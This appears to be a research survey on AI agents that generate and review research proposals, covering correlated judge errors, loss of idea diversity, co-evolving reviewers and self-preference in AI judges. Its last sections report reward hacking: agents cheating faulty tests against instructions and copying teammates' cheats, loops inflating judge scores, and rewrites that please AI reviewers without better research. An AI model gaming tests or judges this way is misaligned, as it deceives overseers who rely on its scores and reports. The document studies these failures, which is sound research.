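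Models from different companies still tended to make similar errors. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges from different families and 0.44 within families, and a panel with one judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. These were classification tasks, and the correlation could be higher or lower when models judge research proposals.

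Other studies found the same problem in models' answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent.

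An average correlation can also hide a blind spot that every model shares. Imagine that 5 per cent of flawed proposals have a fault that no model can see, and that each reviewer independently misses 30 per cent of the others. The chance that all n reviewers miss a flaw is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^n.

One reviewer misses about 34 per cent of flawed proposals, and three together miss 7.6 per cent. No matter how many reviewers the charity adds, together they will still miss at least 5 per cent.

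Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such blind spots in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so a vote, or any other method of choosing among their answers, could be right on at most 94.8 per cent of the problems.

Removing the answer options from questions made a large difference. When a set of 79 science questions was multiple-choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were ten questions (12.7 per cent) that no model got right. Some of the difference must come from losing the chance to guess, and the sample is small. Five language models marked the free answers, so mistakes they share could also have affected the result. The finding is still worrying for open-ended work, because tasks such as writing a research proposal don't come with answer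 options either.

Mixing models helped when they were about equally good. In one of Chen's tests, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. By the formula above, three votes from different models are worth 1.6 independent votes, compared with 1.2 for three votes from one model. On a mathematics test, the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

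When Chen combined models without matching their quality, the weaker ones often outvoted the strongest. On the harder test set, the vote was 10 points less accurate on average than the group's best member. The charity should therefore check that a new reviewer is about as good as the existing one before giving it an equal vote. It might gain more by giving a reviewer different information, such as a register of school equipment, but these studies didn't test that.

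### Ideas that become too alike

Choosing among identical proposals can't improve the result, even if the reviewer is perfect. Training on approved work can make proposals less varied. As Song and colleagues repeated their self-improvement loop, the model became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it at all in many attempts. They suspect that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed them.

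Discussion may also narrow a group's ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in artificial intelligence. For each arrangement tested, groups held 50 separate discussions per topic, each producing one proposal. Most groups had three agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.

The main measure was the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct ideas in a collection. To calculate it, a computer measures how similar in meaning each pair of proposals is. It divides the resulting table of similarities by the number of proposals and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ_i, which add up to one. The score is

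V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Ten identical proposals score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. If five are for the same air-filter study and the other five are for the same study of an unrelated subject, the score is 2. If the split is nine to one, the score falls to 1.4 because nearly all the proposals are the same.

| Type of group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
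| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The interdisciplinary expert groups' proposals scored highest for overall quality and novelty but varied the least. The flat junior groups' proposals varied the most and scored lowest for overall quality. A proposal can seem original on its own and still closely resemble the other 49. In neuroscience, for example, the expert groups repeatedly proposed multi-scale models of synaptic plasticity with clinical uses, while the junior groups' topics ranged from memory replay to alternatives to the standard method of training neural networks.

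The variety scores have some human support. Five PhD students compared sets of proposals, and their majority view of which set was more varied matched the Vendi score 87 per cent of the time. The quality scores are less trustworthy because they came from DeepSeek-V3, the model that had written the proposals. The Vendi score is also not a literal count of ideas. The scores in the table cover all 20 topics together, so the proposals should contain at least 20 ideas, but the score can fall below that because texts about AI research all resemble one another to some extent.

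It is also unclear what made the expert groups' ideas so alike. In leaderless discussions of a single topic, agents labelled as senior scored slightly higher for variety than agents labelled as junior (3.02 against 2.89). Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows ideas only when combined with hierarchy or specialised roles. The evidence that hierarchy reduces variety is mixed. The transcripts give it some support, since collaborators in about 61 per cent of discussions with a leader began by deferring to an earlier speaker, with phrases such as "Building on", and almost never by disagreeing. Within topics, groups with a leader also produced less varied proposals than groups without roles, but the scores across all topics in the table show the opposite.

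Increasing the group size from three agents to seven added almost no variety, though it didn't make the collection narrower. Total variety rose slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Variety per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 because this total was divided among more agents. If the total had stayed at 3.09, variety per agent would have fallen to 0.44.

Ideas became more varied within a discussion even when many discussions produced similar results. Over successive rounds, a group settled on a general direction and explored more variations on it. The charity's agents might start with air filters and go on to noise, maintenance and teachers' sick leave. Someone who read only that discussion would think it wide-ranging, and the similarity would show only if the charity ran the group fifty times and kept getting much the same proposal.

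Chen and colleagues tested several ways of preserving variety. In one, agents wrote down their ideas independently before discussing them. With GPT-5.1, this raised the average score within a topic from 1.66 for a standard discussion to 2.53, but a discussion in which every agent read everything the others had said scored 2.82. With DeepSeek-V3, that format also beat independent drafting in groups without assigned roles, by 3.13 to 2.67, and the two did about equally well in junior groups. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that dense communication narrows the range of ideas.

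Researchers tested sparser communication by randomly dividing the agents into subgroups each round and hiding each subgroup's messages from the others. Variety rose midway through the discussion, and the agents kept challenging one another in later rounds, according to a language model that rated their messages. In a less controlled comparison with the model o1-mini, however, subgroups reduced variety.

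Mixing models gave the most promising result. When the researchers replaced the three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with one agent each on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, variety in the interdisciplinary groups rose by 34 per cent. In junior groups, it fell by 4 per cent in a test on five topics but rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in a larger test on all 20. The larger test is more convincing because it compared the same topics, and variety increased on 19 of them.

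None of these tests measured whether more variety delays a plateau when a group goes through repeated rounds of improvement. More variety probably would, because a reviewer would have more ideas to choose from, but only if the reviewer could recognise the better ones.

### Loops that depend on how people set them up

A loop can also stall because of choices its builders made before it started. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program or prompt after seeing how it performed. They cite a survey in which only 9 per cent of agent systems used any automated design, and they suspect this is partly because these loops are hard to set up.

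They first varied the starting point. In two data-modelling competitions, the improver began with either one large function or several smaller ones, with equivalent instructions. On a task about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the best result from several functions beat 86.6 per cent of human entries, compared with 72.7 per cent for one function. On house prices, one function did better, beating 75.6 per cent of entries compared with 54.6 per cent for several. These are the best of five runs, and the average accuracies on the spaceship task were almost identical. Still, some starting points may make good solutions harder to reach, so a loop that has stopped improving may not have reached the limit of its model.

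The amount of evidence from each attempt also mattered. Nie and colleagues had a model write programs to play eight Atari games. In four games, the programs improved more when the model saw a long stretch of play before each revision, and in the other four when it revised after a single move. A long record can show the delayed effects of a decision, while a short one allows more frequent corrections.

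Finally, they varied how many example attempts the improver saw at once while revising a prompt for reasoning questions. Showing it more examples often sped up early progress, but the gains could level off. With one example, progress was more erratic but sometimes continued longer. On held-out questions, one example worked best for three of eight tasks, three examples for another three, and five for the remaining two. On film recommendations, accuracy was 89 per cent with one example, 68 with three and 81 with five.

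These choices also affected one another. The researchers tried 18 combinations while improving the scaffold of an agent that does command-line tasks. The best combination solved 12 of 15 test tasks on one benchmark but only 4 of 15 on another, where a different combination came first with 6. With so few tasks, luck probably explains much of this. The 18 versions solved an average of 8 tasks on the first benchmark. If they had all been equally good and their errors independent, the best would still have solved between 11 and 12 on average.

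Nie and colleagues did find a promising rule for dividing limited space between more tasks and longer records. If the improver sees B tasks and L steps of each, the number of tokens it must read is approximately

C = c_code + B(c_task + c_step × L),

where c_code is the length of the program, c_task is the length of each task's description and similar material, and c_step is the length of one recorded step. The rule sets L at about two-thirds of c_task/c_step, then includes as many tasks as will fit. If a description takes as much space as twelve steps, for example, the improver should see about eight steps of each task.

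The researchers chose the two-thirds figure using command-line tasks and then applied the rule to software engineering, where it gave about 51 steps. They compared three ways of dividing the space at each of five budgets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule's choices scored only 0.003 below the best option on average, compared with 0.029 below for always choosing the longest records and 0.031 below for always choosing the most tasks. The rule was less reliable when they set it using software engineering and applied it to command-line tasks. Its choices then scored 0.038 below the best option on average, and one scored 0.441 when another option scored 0.626.

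## Can the reviewers improve along with the agents they review?

Reviewers can improve along with the agents they review, and several systems from 2026 got better results this way than with a fixed reviewer. The main safeguard is an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known correct judgements. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. For research papers, however, the evidence that this produces better work comes entirely from other language models.

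### A fixed ceiling or a moving target

As the previous section explained, a loop stalls once its reviewer approves everything the writer produces. The obvious remedy is to let the reviewer change too, but then a change in scores no longer shows whether the proposals have improved. Acceptances rise if the reviewer becomes more lenient, even when the proposals are no better, and may fall if it becomes stricter, even when the proposals improve. A group that can choose its own reviewer can raise its score most easily by choosing a lenient one.

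*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid both problems. The system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, which holds that species must keep adapting to one another just to survive. A fixed test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it", Iacob says in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge news item about the work.

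In one of the team's control runs, the reviewer stayed the same throughout. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the papers used to check the writer's progress, so a better writer could not have scored any higher. Conferences had accepted only half of the human papers in the same dataset.

### How a new reviewer takes over

The system searches an archive of agents that edit their own code, as Hyperagents does. Each entry in the archive contains a worker, such as a paper writer, a reviewer, and a third agent that can edit all of them. The search runs in epochs:

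1. The system freezes the current reviewer.
2. Agents produce edited copies of themselves, and the frozen reviewer scores the work of every worker. Meanwhile, the new reviewers in the archive judge examples from the anchor. For paper reviewers, these are human papers with known conference decisions.
3. At a checkpoint, the system compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers. A challenger takes over only if its cautious score on the anchor is higher.
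4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that the old reviewer gave. It keeps results that didn't depend on that reviewer, such as those of software tests.

If a reviewer has judged S anchor examples correctly and F wrongly, its cautious score is the 5 per cent quantile of

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

This distribution shows how plausible each value of the reviewer's true accuracy is, given its record and assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. The true accuracy has a 95 per cent chance of being above the 5 per cent quantile, which is the cautious score. A challenger with 8 correct judgements out of 10 has a cautious score of about 0.53, so it doesn't replace a reviewer with 70 out of 100, whose score is about 0.62. Even five correct judgements out of five give a score of only 0.61.

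The rule reduces the influence of luck without removing it, especially when many challengers compete.

Replacing a reviewer creates extra work, because the search must re-evaluate old agents before it can rank them with the same confidence. The gaps between checkpoints therefore double, with checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. The main runs were limited to 12,288 evaluations, so their last checkpoint came after 8,192. Even if the reviewer changed at every checkpoint, the system would have to deal with at most 16,383 old scores in total. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the maximum would be 750,300. The wider spacing also gives later reviewers, which have done better on the anchor, more time to influence the search.

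Freezing the reviewer during an epoch gives each agent a fixed chance of passing each task. Iacob and colleagues prove that an agent's measured success rate then converges on its true average as evaluations accumulate. The search can therefore estimate how often an agent satisfies the current reviewer, but the proof doesn't establish that the reviewer is right, or that agents get better from one epoch to the next.

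The guarantee also assumes that the underlying model stays the same, but a company may update its model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The reviewer occasionally marks an example from a set that people have already marked. The examples and the human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the results must come from the reviewer.

Erasing the old scores allows a new reviewer to redirect the search. In a control run that kept them, replacing the reviewer hardly changed the ranking of agents, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings. When the scores were erased, the correlation settled well below 1 and stayed there, though the strongest line of agents usually survived.

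A different ranking isn't necessarily better. In tests with a cheaper model, reviewers were 95.0 per cent accurate on the anchor with erasure and 92.9 per cent accurate without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Replacing the reviewer seemed to matter more. In runs without the adversarial step described below, accuracy was 91.2 per cent with replacement and 78.2 per cent with a fixed reviewer.

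### Results for papers, proofs and code

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar archive search in which a fixed reviewer scored the work. These are the results for the best agents from each search:

| Measure | Fixed reviewer | Evolving reviewer | Another comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% | – |
| Average score for proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 4.07 (hand-built system) |
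| Proofs with full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% | 55.0% (hand-built system) |
| DeepSWE coding tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% | 68.8% (same model, standard scaffold) |

The two coders passed 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The lead fell from two tasks to one when the underlying model spent more effort on reasoning.

The reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to this lead. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80 per cent of the patches that failed the tests, and the search produced the winning coder before the last reviewer took over. The coder may instead have benefited from edits intended for the reviewer, since 83 per cent of the accepted patches that changed code altered code that both agents used or changed both agents.

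The proof writers attempted 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and three AI graders marked each proof. The hand-built system, a pipeline for checking and revising proofs, had reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The evolved writer's higher average depended on the grader from its own search, which gave it full marks on 60 per cent of problems, compared with 40 and 45 per cent from the other two graders. Without that grader, its average falls to 4.03, just below the hand-built system's 4.08 but above the fixed-reviewer search's 3.60.

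The evolved grader may have been right, because it agreed with human marks on a separate set of proofs more often than the other graders did. But all three graders gave the hand-built system full marks on 55 per cent of problems, so they disagreed mainly about the writer that had evolved with one of them. With only 20 problems, the differences in average score could also be due to chance.

The gain in paper writing was much larger. Each writer received the titles and abstracts of 100 real papers and wrote a full paper for each. The best writer came from a search that used about five times as many tokens as the baseline search. However, by the time it had used roughly as many tokens as the baseline, the same search had already produced a writer with an acceptance rate of 38.8 per cent. The extra searching therefore added little, and a larger token budget can't explain the gain.

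The reviewers on the panel differed greatly in how many papers they accepted:

| Reviewer | Human papers | Papers by the baseline's writer | Papers by the best evolved writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's hand-written prompt | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 32% | 10% | 31% |

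The last reviewer came from the same search as the winning writer. Excluding that reviewer, the panel's average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7 to 43.7 per cent, so the gain did not come only from the writer adapting to its own reviewer. But all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers. Although the reviewers had different instructions and code, they probably made many of the same mistakes, since Kohli found highly correlated errors even among models from different companies.

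No human judged the papers, and human reviewers would be especially useful here because the writer presumably invented any experimental details that were not in the abstract. It began as a single call to a language model, without tools, and the recorded edits that led to the best version don't include a way to run experiments. Those edits raised the target length, improved how the writer continued papers that had broken off, recovered papers delivered in the wrong format, and added an instruction to keep claims within the evidence. They could make a paper more complete and more careful, but they couldn't supply the missing experimental evidence.

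### Correcting leniency towards machine-written papers

The baseline search's reviewer was much more lenient towards machine-written papers. It accepted 45 per cent of human papers but between 64 and 86 per cent of machine-written ones, depending on the writer. (The next section discusses this kind of bias.) This leniency isn't inevitable, since the reviewer using Sakana AI's prompt was stricter towards machine-written papers, but it also rejected most good human papers.

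To correct the leniency, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial step. When a challenger replaces a reviewer, the system collects the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. During the next epoch, new reviewers earn credit for rejecting these papers. Their objective is

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good human papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad human papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the collected machine-written papers that it rejects. "Good" and "bad" here refer to the conference's decisions. In practice, the system uses cautious estimates of all three.

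A reviewer can't do well on this objective just by being strict. If it rejects everything, it scores 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, the same as if it accepts everything or tosses a coin.

The search selected a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the reviewer it replaced. The test contained 50 good papers and 50 bad ones, so these figures imply that, after the correction, the reviewer accepted 31 of the good papers instead of 38, and 1 of the bad papers instead of 4.

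Under this formula, the old reviewer would score 0.76/2 + 0.92/4 = 0.61 on the human papers alone, and the new one 0.62/2 + 0.98/4 = 0.555. The machine-written papers count for a quarter of the total, so the new reviewer scores higher overall if its rejection rate on them is more than 22 percentage points above the old one's.

The two reviewers differed mainly in a few sentences of their instructions. The old instructions were to accept a coherent paper with adequate evidence, even if its presentation was flawed. The new instructions listed conditions that every paper must meet, followed by "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." Both sets of instructions had appeared early in the search, and the adversarial objective determined which one prevailed.

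Equal acceptance rates for human and machine-written papers don't show that a reviewer is fair, because the papers may not be equally good. Half of the human papers had been good enough for a conference, while the machine-written ones reported research that nobody had done. A fair reviewer should probably have accepted far fewer of the machine-written papers. The rates were also equal only for writers from the same search as the reviewer, and the new reviewer accepted 10 per cent of papers by the baseline's writer.

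The adversarial step could also cause the opposite problem in future, because it treats every machine-written paper in the collection as deserving rejection without anyone checking whether it does. If writers began to produce sound papers, the objective would still reward reviewers for rejecting them. One remedy would be to have human experts judge a sample of the collected papers before the system uses them.

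### What the anchor cannot certify

The anchor contained only human papers, so it couldn't reveal leniency towards machine-written ones. The lenient reviewer from the baseline search was the most accurate on held-out human papers, at 88 per cent, so by that measure alone the adversarial step made reviewing worse.

The charity would face the same difficulty if it used 50 old proposals and the funders' decisions as its anchor. A challenger that predicted those decisions better than the current reviewer could replace it, even if it had only learned that funders dislike long proposals. And if none of the old studies used air-quality sensors, the anchor couldn't show whether the new reviewer would notice unreliable sensors in a new proposal.

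An anchor also limits how many times reviewers can improve. Suppose an anchor has N equally weighted examples and every challenger judges all of them. To take over, a challenger must get at least one more example right than the current reviewer, so there can be at most N replacements. Iacob and colleagues prove this for a single fixed anchor. Once a reviewer gets every example right, no challenger can replace it, and the group again has a reviewer that never changes.

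In a blog post about an earlier version of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues propose treating the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, such as the adversarial one. This could take reviewers beyond the anchor, but each new objective would need its own justification, because the anchor can't show whether an objective is good. The researchers describe their results as early and their searches as short.

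### Critics that go stale

Other experiments support the idea that a reviewer should change along with the agent it reviews. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic and an agent together by reinforcement learning. They found that a frozen critic's advice became less useful as the agent improved. A weaker agent's mistakes are often obvious enough for a general hint to help, while a more capable agent needs to know exactly where a subtle fault lies.

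In their system, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and receives a score s₀ from outside the group. The critic writes several different criticisms, and the agent tries again with each one. If a new attempt scores s₁, the critic's reward is

ln((1 - s₀ + η)/(1 - s₁ + η)),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring η, the critic earns 0.69 for helping the agent go from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.06 for helping it go from 0.10 to 0.15. The critic therefore still has a reason to look for the last few faults when most of the work is good.

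Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored an average of 77.9 when trained with the critic, compared with 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The four sets of tasks included shopping on a simulated website and handling objects in a simulated house. Every attempt had an outside score, so the critic gained nothing from praising bad work, but a critic of research proposals would not have that check.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a similar method for writing tasks without an answer key. The critic and the writer take turns training, partly because a stronger writer may be able to follow advice that was once too difficult. For example, the charity's writer might at first be unable to redesign a study when the reviewer asks, but succeed after some training.

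In *DUET*, Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a reviewer learns from a changing agent. They left the models' weights alone and alternated between rewriting the instructions of a solver, which does the tasks, and those of a grader, which scores the solver's work. To measure the grader's skill, they gave it pairs of answers to long financial questions and counted how often it scored the better answer higher.

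At first, the grader agreed with the benchmark's evaluator on 67.9 per cent of pairs. This rose to 75.0 per cent when the solver also changed, but only to 68.8 per cent when the solver stayed fixed, probably because a fixed solver keeps making the same kinds of mistake and the grader soon has little left to learn. The solver's score rose from 92.8 to 96.5 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for the best rival method that used a fixed grader.

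The grader's gain also depended on how DUET chose tasks and which agents it rewrote in each round. DUET returns more often to tasks whose scores are still changing. When it worked through the tasks in a fixed order instead, the grader's agreement ended at 62.7 per cent, lower than before training. When it rewrote both agents in every round, agreement ended at 70.1 per cent. Letting a reviewer evolve can therefore make it worse, and the decline could be detected only with labelled pairs.

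Gao and colleagues did not collect human judgements, and the benchmark's evaluator for these questions was a language model. A grader that agrees with that evaluator 75 per cent of the time may have become better at judging financial research, or it may only have learned to match the evaluator's judgements more closely.

### Smaller anchors, and none at all

Experts' time is expensive, so it matters how few trusted judgements a group needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, used an anchor of only ten trusted examples. Their system, Double Ratchet, builds a reviewer from small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. It searches for a combination of detectors that agrees with both the anchor and the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled work. The researchers audit the result with a second anchor that the search doesn't use.

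Ten examples are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an excellent one. Even a reviewer that judges all ten correctly gets a cautious score of only 0.76 under the Red Queen system's formula. But ten examples can help rule out a useless reviewer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the search ended with a detector that had no content. For the charity, the equivalent might be a check that every proposal has a title, which would never cause disagreement or find a serious fault.

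With the safeguards in place, agents using the evolved reviewer improved 88 to 110 per cent as much as they did with correct answers or the best available marking scheme. The tasks were writing code, writing database queries and producing reports. Only the reports resemble the charity's work, and for those the evolved reviewer was compared with a marking scheme that might itself have been poor.

The agents found a way to exploit the marking scheme for reports. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs it could decide. The anchor had not been enough to prevent reward hacking, so the system also needed a judge outside the loop.

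*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates its reviewer without an anchor. The reviewer uses tools to inspect the finished work, for instance reading a spreadsheet's cells to check the totals. A new version of the reviewer examines the same work as the old one, and a fixed judge compares their reports. The new version takes over only if the judge picks its report in both reading orders.

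The researchers tested this on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks:

| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the original reviewer | 31.2% |
| Red Queen system, adapted to work without an anchor | 33.7% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% |
| The same, with a fixed reviewer | 35.4% |
| The same, with an evolving reviewer that makes no new inspections | 34.3% |
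| Search using the benchmark's real scores | 42.6% |

The comparison with the Red Queen system is weak evidence about the original design, which relies on its anchor, but the figures suggest that inspecting the work helped more than letting the reviewer evolve. Evolution added only 1.6 points, and results varied by about two points between runs, though evolution also helped on two other sets of tasks.

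Another test gives stronger evidence that the reviewer itself improved. Lin and colleagues had the original and evolved reviewers choose from the same six attempts at each task, so better work by the agents couldn't explain a difference in results. The evolved reviewer's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often.

These improvements lasted for only one task, after which the system returned to its original instructions. The agent, the reviewer and the judge also ran on the same model, so they could all misread the evidence in the same way. In one case, the reviewer mistook the time a file was saved for the date of a business transaction and chose an attempt that had failed.

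The charity's reviewer could use the same approach to open the budget, recalculate the totals and make this a routine check while revising the proposal. But if the reviewer and the judge both wrongly assumed that few schools already own air filters, recalculating the budget would not reveal the mistake. One anchor example in which an expert had rejected a proposal for making that assumption could reveal it.

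## How can one tell a real improvement from a better score?

Agents that have really improved also do better on new tasks and when rated by judges who had no part in producing the improvement. Their scores can also rise through luck, learning what the judge likes, or cheating. All three have raised agents' scores in recent experiments, so a group's own scores are weak evidence that it has improved.

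### How scores rise without better work

Suppose the charity's writer drafts ten versions of the air-filter proposal, the reviewer marks each one, and the editor keeps the version with the highest mark. The reviewer is fair but imprecise, so

mark = q + e,

where q is the version's quality and e is a random error. Suppose both are measured from their averages and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten marks will then be about 2.18 on average. But the expected quality of a version with a given mark is only

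mark × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e)),

which here is half the mark. The chosen version really is better than average, by 1.09, but the other 1.09 is luck. If the reviewer marked it again with a fresh error, the mark would fall by half on average.

A second marking exposes luck, but it doesn't expose a consistent bias. If the reviewer always rewards confident prose, the writer can gain marks by sounding confident. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test for the worst case, in which the judge's average score S rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of quality Q falls:

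S(t+1) > S(t) and Q(t+1) < Q(t).

This can happen when developers train the model, but it can also happen when the model's weights stay fixed, such as when an editor chooses among finished drafts or agents rewrite their own instructions.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) first showed this kind of reward hacking in a loop where people and the model used the same marking scheme. One model both revised and judged 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people with a background in the humanities then marked each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

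With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose and then levelled off, while the human marks stagnated and fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of marks showed continued improvement. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without its history gave marks close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the conversation between author and judge. The inflation was clear when author and judge had seen the same earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one had seen more than the other. The charity could cheaply guard against it by showing each draft to a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier rounds.

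GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and the human marks for its later essays rose. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but it still occurs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on loops that used models released in 2026, mainly to review contracts and other legal documents. In one loop, new instructions raised the judge's approval of an agent's reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

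Another loop was meant to bring a judge's marks closer to reference marks. It replaced the whole marking scheme with placeholder text, and the software could no longer read the judge's replies, so it entered a default mark of 3 out of 5 every time. Because 3 was nearer the human average than the judge's real marks were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change. These are single cases from one developer's work, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

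Research papers can also score higher without better research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 conference submissions without doing any new research, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more, which suggests that a more capable model may also be better at pleasing a judge. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), however, self-revision left agents' scores for written papers unchanged or lower, though it raised their scores for ideas and experiments by two to three points.

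### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or other machine-written work too highly. It is hard to tell whether a rating is too high, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

The crudest measure of self-preference compares the marks a model gives to its own work and to other models' work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports this measure for ten judges. Kimi K2.6 marked its own work higher by 1.09 points, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model marked their own work lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points, and the other five differences were not significant. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the texts.

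Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, explain why earlier studies found so much of it. Those studies looked at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and counted how often the judge still chose its own. But a judge that couldn't answer a question may not be able to recognise the right answer either, and may choose wrongly whoever wrote the options. So the researchers replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and calculated

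self-preference = P(chooses its own worse answer) − P(chooses another model's worse answer).

As a judge on reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3 per cent of the time. Subtracting the rate at which it chose another model's wrong answer left 6.5 percentage points. Across the experiments the researchers repeated, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the self-preference the original method measured.

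The self-preference that remains after the correction may still matter for open-ended work. On a set of general requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, but the next three sizes showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. This is only weak evidence that more capable judges favour their own answers more, because it comes from one family of older models and a panel of other models decided which answers were worse.

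The correction also can't detect a general preference for machine-written text, because both answers come from machines. The previous section's lenient reviewer, which accepted far more machine-written papers than human ones, could pass this test. A judge from another company may not be neutral either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, as well as models from their own family.

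Differences in strictness between judges can be larger than any of these biases. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, three agents reviewed the same 117 papers, and the strictest agent's average mark was 2.8 points below the most lenient agent's. The most lenient agent did not rate its own papers highest. The charity should therefore not compare one judge's marks from last month with another judge's marks from this month.

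### How cheating spreads through a group

In a group, a trick that one agent discovers can become common practice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments, with the design, sample size and predictions recorded before each one began. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. About four in five of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

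Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to work around the test. An honest agent could submit a correct solution and fail, or stop and report the fault, so an agent that passed had almost always cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

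Even in the first round, when the record was empty and gave them no example to copy, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share that cheated fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34 per cent) also cheated.

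The likely reason is that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes that approval, but agents can still copy the working code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might remove both the approval and the code, though Vaid has not tested this.

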